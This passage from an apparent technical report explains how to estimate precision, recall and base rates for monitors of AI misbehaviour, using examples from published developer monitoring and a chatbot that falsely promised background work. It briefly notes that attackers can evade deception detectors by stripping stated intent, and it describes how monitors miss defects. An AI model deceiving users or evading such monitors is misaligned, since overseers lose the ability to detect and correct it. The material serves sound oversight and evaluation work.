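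The rest of a conversation sometimes helps a labeler judge a response. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a case in which ChatGPT promised to work in the background and give the user the result later. Hours later it admitted that it couldn't, so its earlier promises were clearly false. But the admission doesn't show whether the model had intended to mislead anyone.

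When labels depend on intent, precision can only be given as a range, and adding more labels won't narrow it. If 450 of the 10,890 flags are clearly deliberate deception, 900 are ambiguous and the rest are harmless, precision is 4% if the ambiguous cases count as negatives and 12% if they count as positives. Excluding the ambiguous cases gives a single figure but leaves out two thirds of the flags that might be deception.

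Recall is even harder to estimate. Stated intent makes a case easier for both the detector and the reviewer to recognize, so a test limited to unambiguous cases probably overstates recall. Red-teaming doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker who wants to evade a deception detector will first remove any stated intent from the transcript, and reviewers then can't confirm that the detector missed a deception.

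A developer can avoid much of this by defining a positive as a specific action by the agent, such as copying a password to an outside server. System records can establish whether that happened, and red-teamers can clearly demonstrate when the detector misses it. The resulting precision is well defined, but it applies only to copying passwords. This definition counts accidents as positives and excludes deception that leaves no such record.

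### What developers publish about real use

In March 2026, OpenAI reported on its monitoring of internal coding agents. Over tens of millions of sessions, the monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. OpenAI said it couldn't measure missed cases with confidence.

A reader can calculate from this that moderate alerts occurred in somewhere between one session in 10,000 and one in 100,000. This is an alert rate, not a base rate. The two are related by:

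π = alert rate × precision / recall

Suppose there were 20 million sessions and half of the alerts were correct. The base rate would be one session in 36,000 if the monitor caught 90% of moderate misbehavior, but one in 2,000 if it caught only 5%. The monitor also flagged everything that employees had reported independently, but employees report what they notice, so this is weak evidence of how well it catches subtle cases. Wide coverage doesn't imply high recall either. OpenAI monitors 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but monika_j and Hobbhahn treat a monitor's coverage and its ability to detect misbehavior as separate claims that need separate tests.

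The absence of alerts at the highest level is also hard to interpret. Zhang, Wang and Lei studied an automated check that passed all 100 conversations in a batch in which people confirmed 23 defects. The Rogan-Gladen estimator can't correct a measured rate of zero, because the result is always zero or negative. The check missed the defects partly because of how the software was designed. In a later set of 220 conversations, the language-model judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the final check ignored those notes and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule. OpenAI's monitor may not have such a fault, but a count of zero can't rule it out.

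*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, which OpenAI published in October 2026, lists several ways of testing the company's monitors. Tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks measure recall on those cases, and red-teaming looks for ways to evade the monitors. Of the listed methods, only audits of current internal traffic could yield a base rate, if the auditors also sample unflagged cases with known selection probabilities.

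The weapons classifiers of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of production traffic. This is also an alert rate, and the classifiers' precision depends heavily on how much of the traffic was harmful. At 90% recall, precision would be 90% if 0.05% of exchanges were harmful, 18% if 0.01% were, and 1.8% if 0.001% were. The flag rate gives an upper bound on the base rate only if recall is known. With 90% recall, at most 0.056% of exchanges could be harmful, but with 30% recall, up to 0.17% could be. The older system flagged 0.38%, and a reader can't tell from the two rates alone whether the flags that disappeared were false.

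Other publications give ratios or individual cases. Sheahan reports that conversations in which the user's mood worsens are roughly twice as likely to violate OpenAI's rules for its models. That helps reviewers decide where to look, but it would be true whether the violation rates were 2% and 1% or 0.02% and 0.01%. The same study gives F1 scores for the judges on a test set with extra problem cases, so those scores don't apply to ordinary traffic. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. These are useful for designing tests, but they can't be used to calculate a rate because the cases were selected and the total number of sessions isn't given.

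Anthropic's estimate from the start of this report, that fewer than 0.0002% of completions contain one kind of dishonesty, is closer to a base rate. That figure would include any false positives, so the pipeline must have mislabeled fewer than one honest completion in 500,000. The main uncertainty is the pipeline's sensitivity. If it found only one dishonest completion in ten, the true rate could be up to 0.002%.

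### Working with an unknown base rate

Once a detector is running, a company can measure its precision by reviewing flags, without knowing π. It needs π to predict precision before release or for another product. If it knows only a range for π, it should report the matching range for precision. With the base rate range of 0.07% to 0.22% given above, precision in the running example would be between 6% and 17%.

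It can also turn the question around and ask how common misbehavior must be for the detector to be useful. If *T* is the lowest acceptable precision, the break-even base rate is:

break-even π = *T* × FPR / [*T* × FPR + (1 − *T*) × recall]

The table gives this rate for the running example, along with the values at either end of the confidence interval for its false-positive rate.

| Precision needed | Break-even base rate | If the false-positive rate is 0.5% | If it is 1.8% |
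|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.011% | 0.006% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 0.12% | 0.06% | 0.22% |
| 50% | 1.1% | 0.55% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 9.1% | 4.8% | 15% |

If catching one violation justifies 100 human reviews, review is worthwhile at a precision of 1% or more. A base rate between 0.07% and 0.22% is well above the rate needed for that precision, even at the higher false-positive rate. It is also well below the rate needed for 50% precision, so the company shouldn't suspend accounts automatically if it wants most suspensions to be justified. Both decisions are clear even though the base rate is uncertain by a factor of three. The company would need a better estimate only for a use that requires a precision of around 10%.

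Base rates also change, for instance when a new jailbreak spreads, and the number of flags is a poor guide to these changes. If the base rate in the running example doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, the number of flags would rise by only 8%, because most flags are false. The number would rise by the same amount if the false-positive rate went from 1% to 1.09%, perhaps because more chemistry students had started using the product. The company can distinguish the two cases by reviewing a random sample of flags, because the share that are correct would rise from 8.3% to 15% in the first case and fall to 7.6% in the second. To detect the difference reliably, it needs to review several hundred flags from each period, with reviewers applying the same standard throughout.
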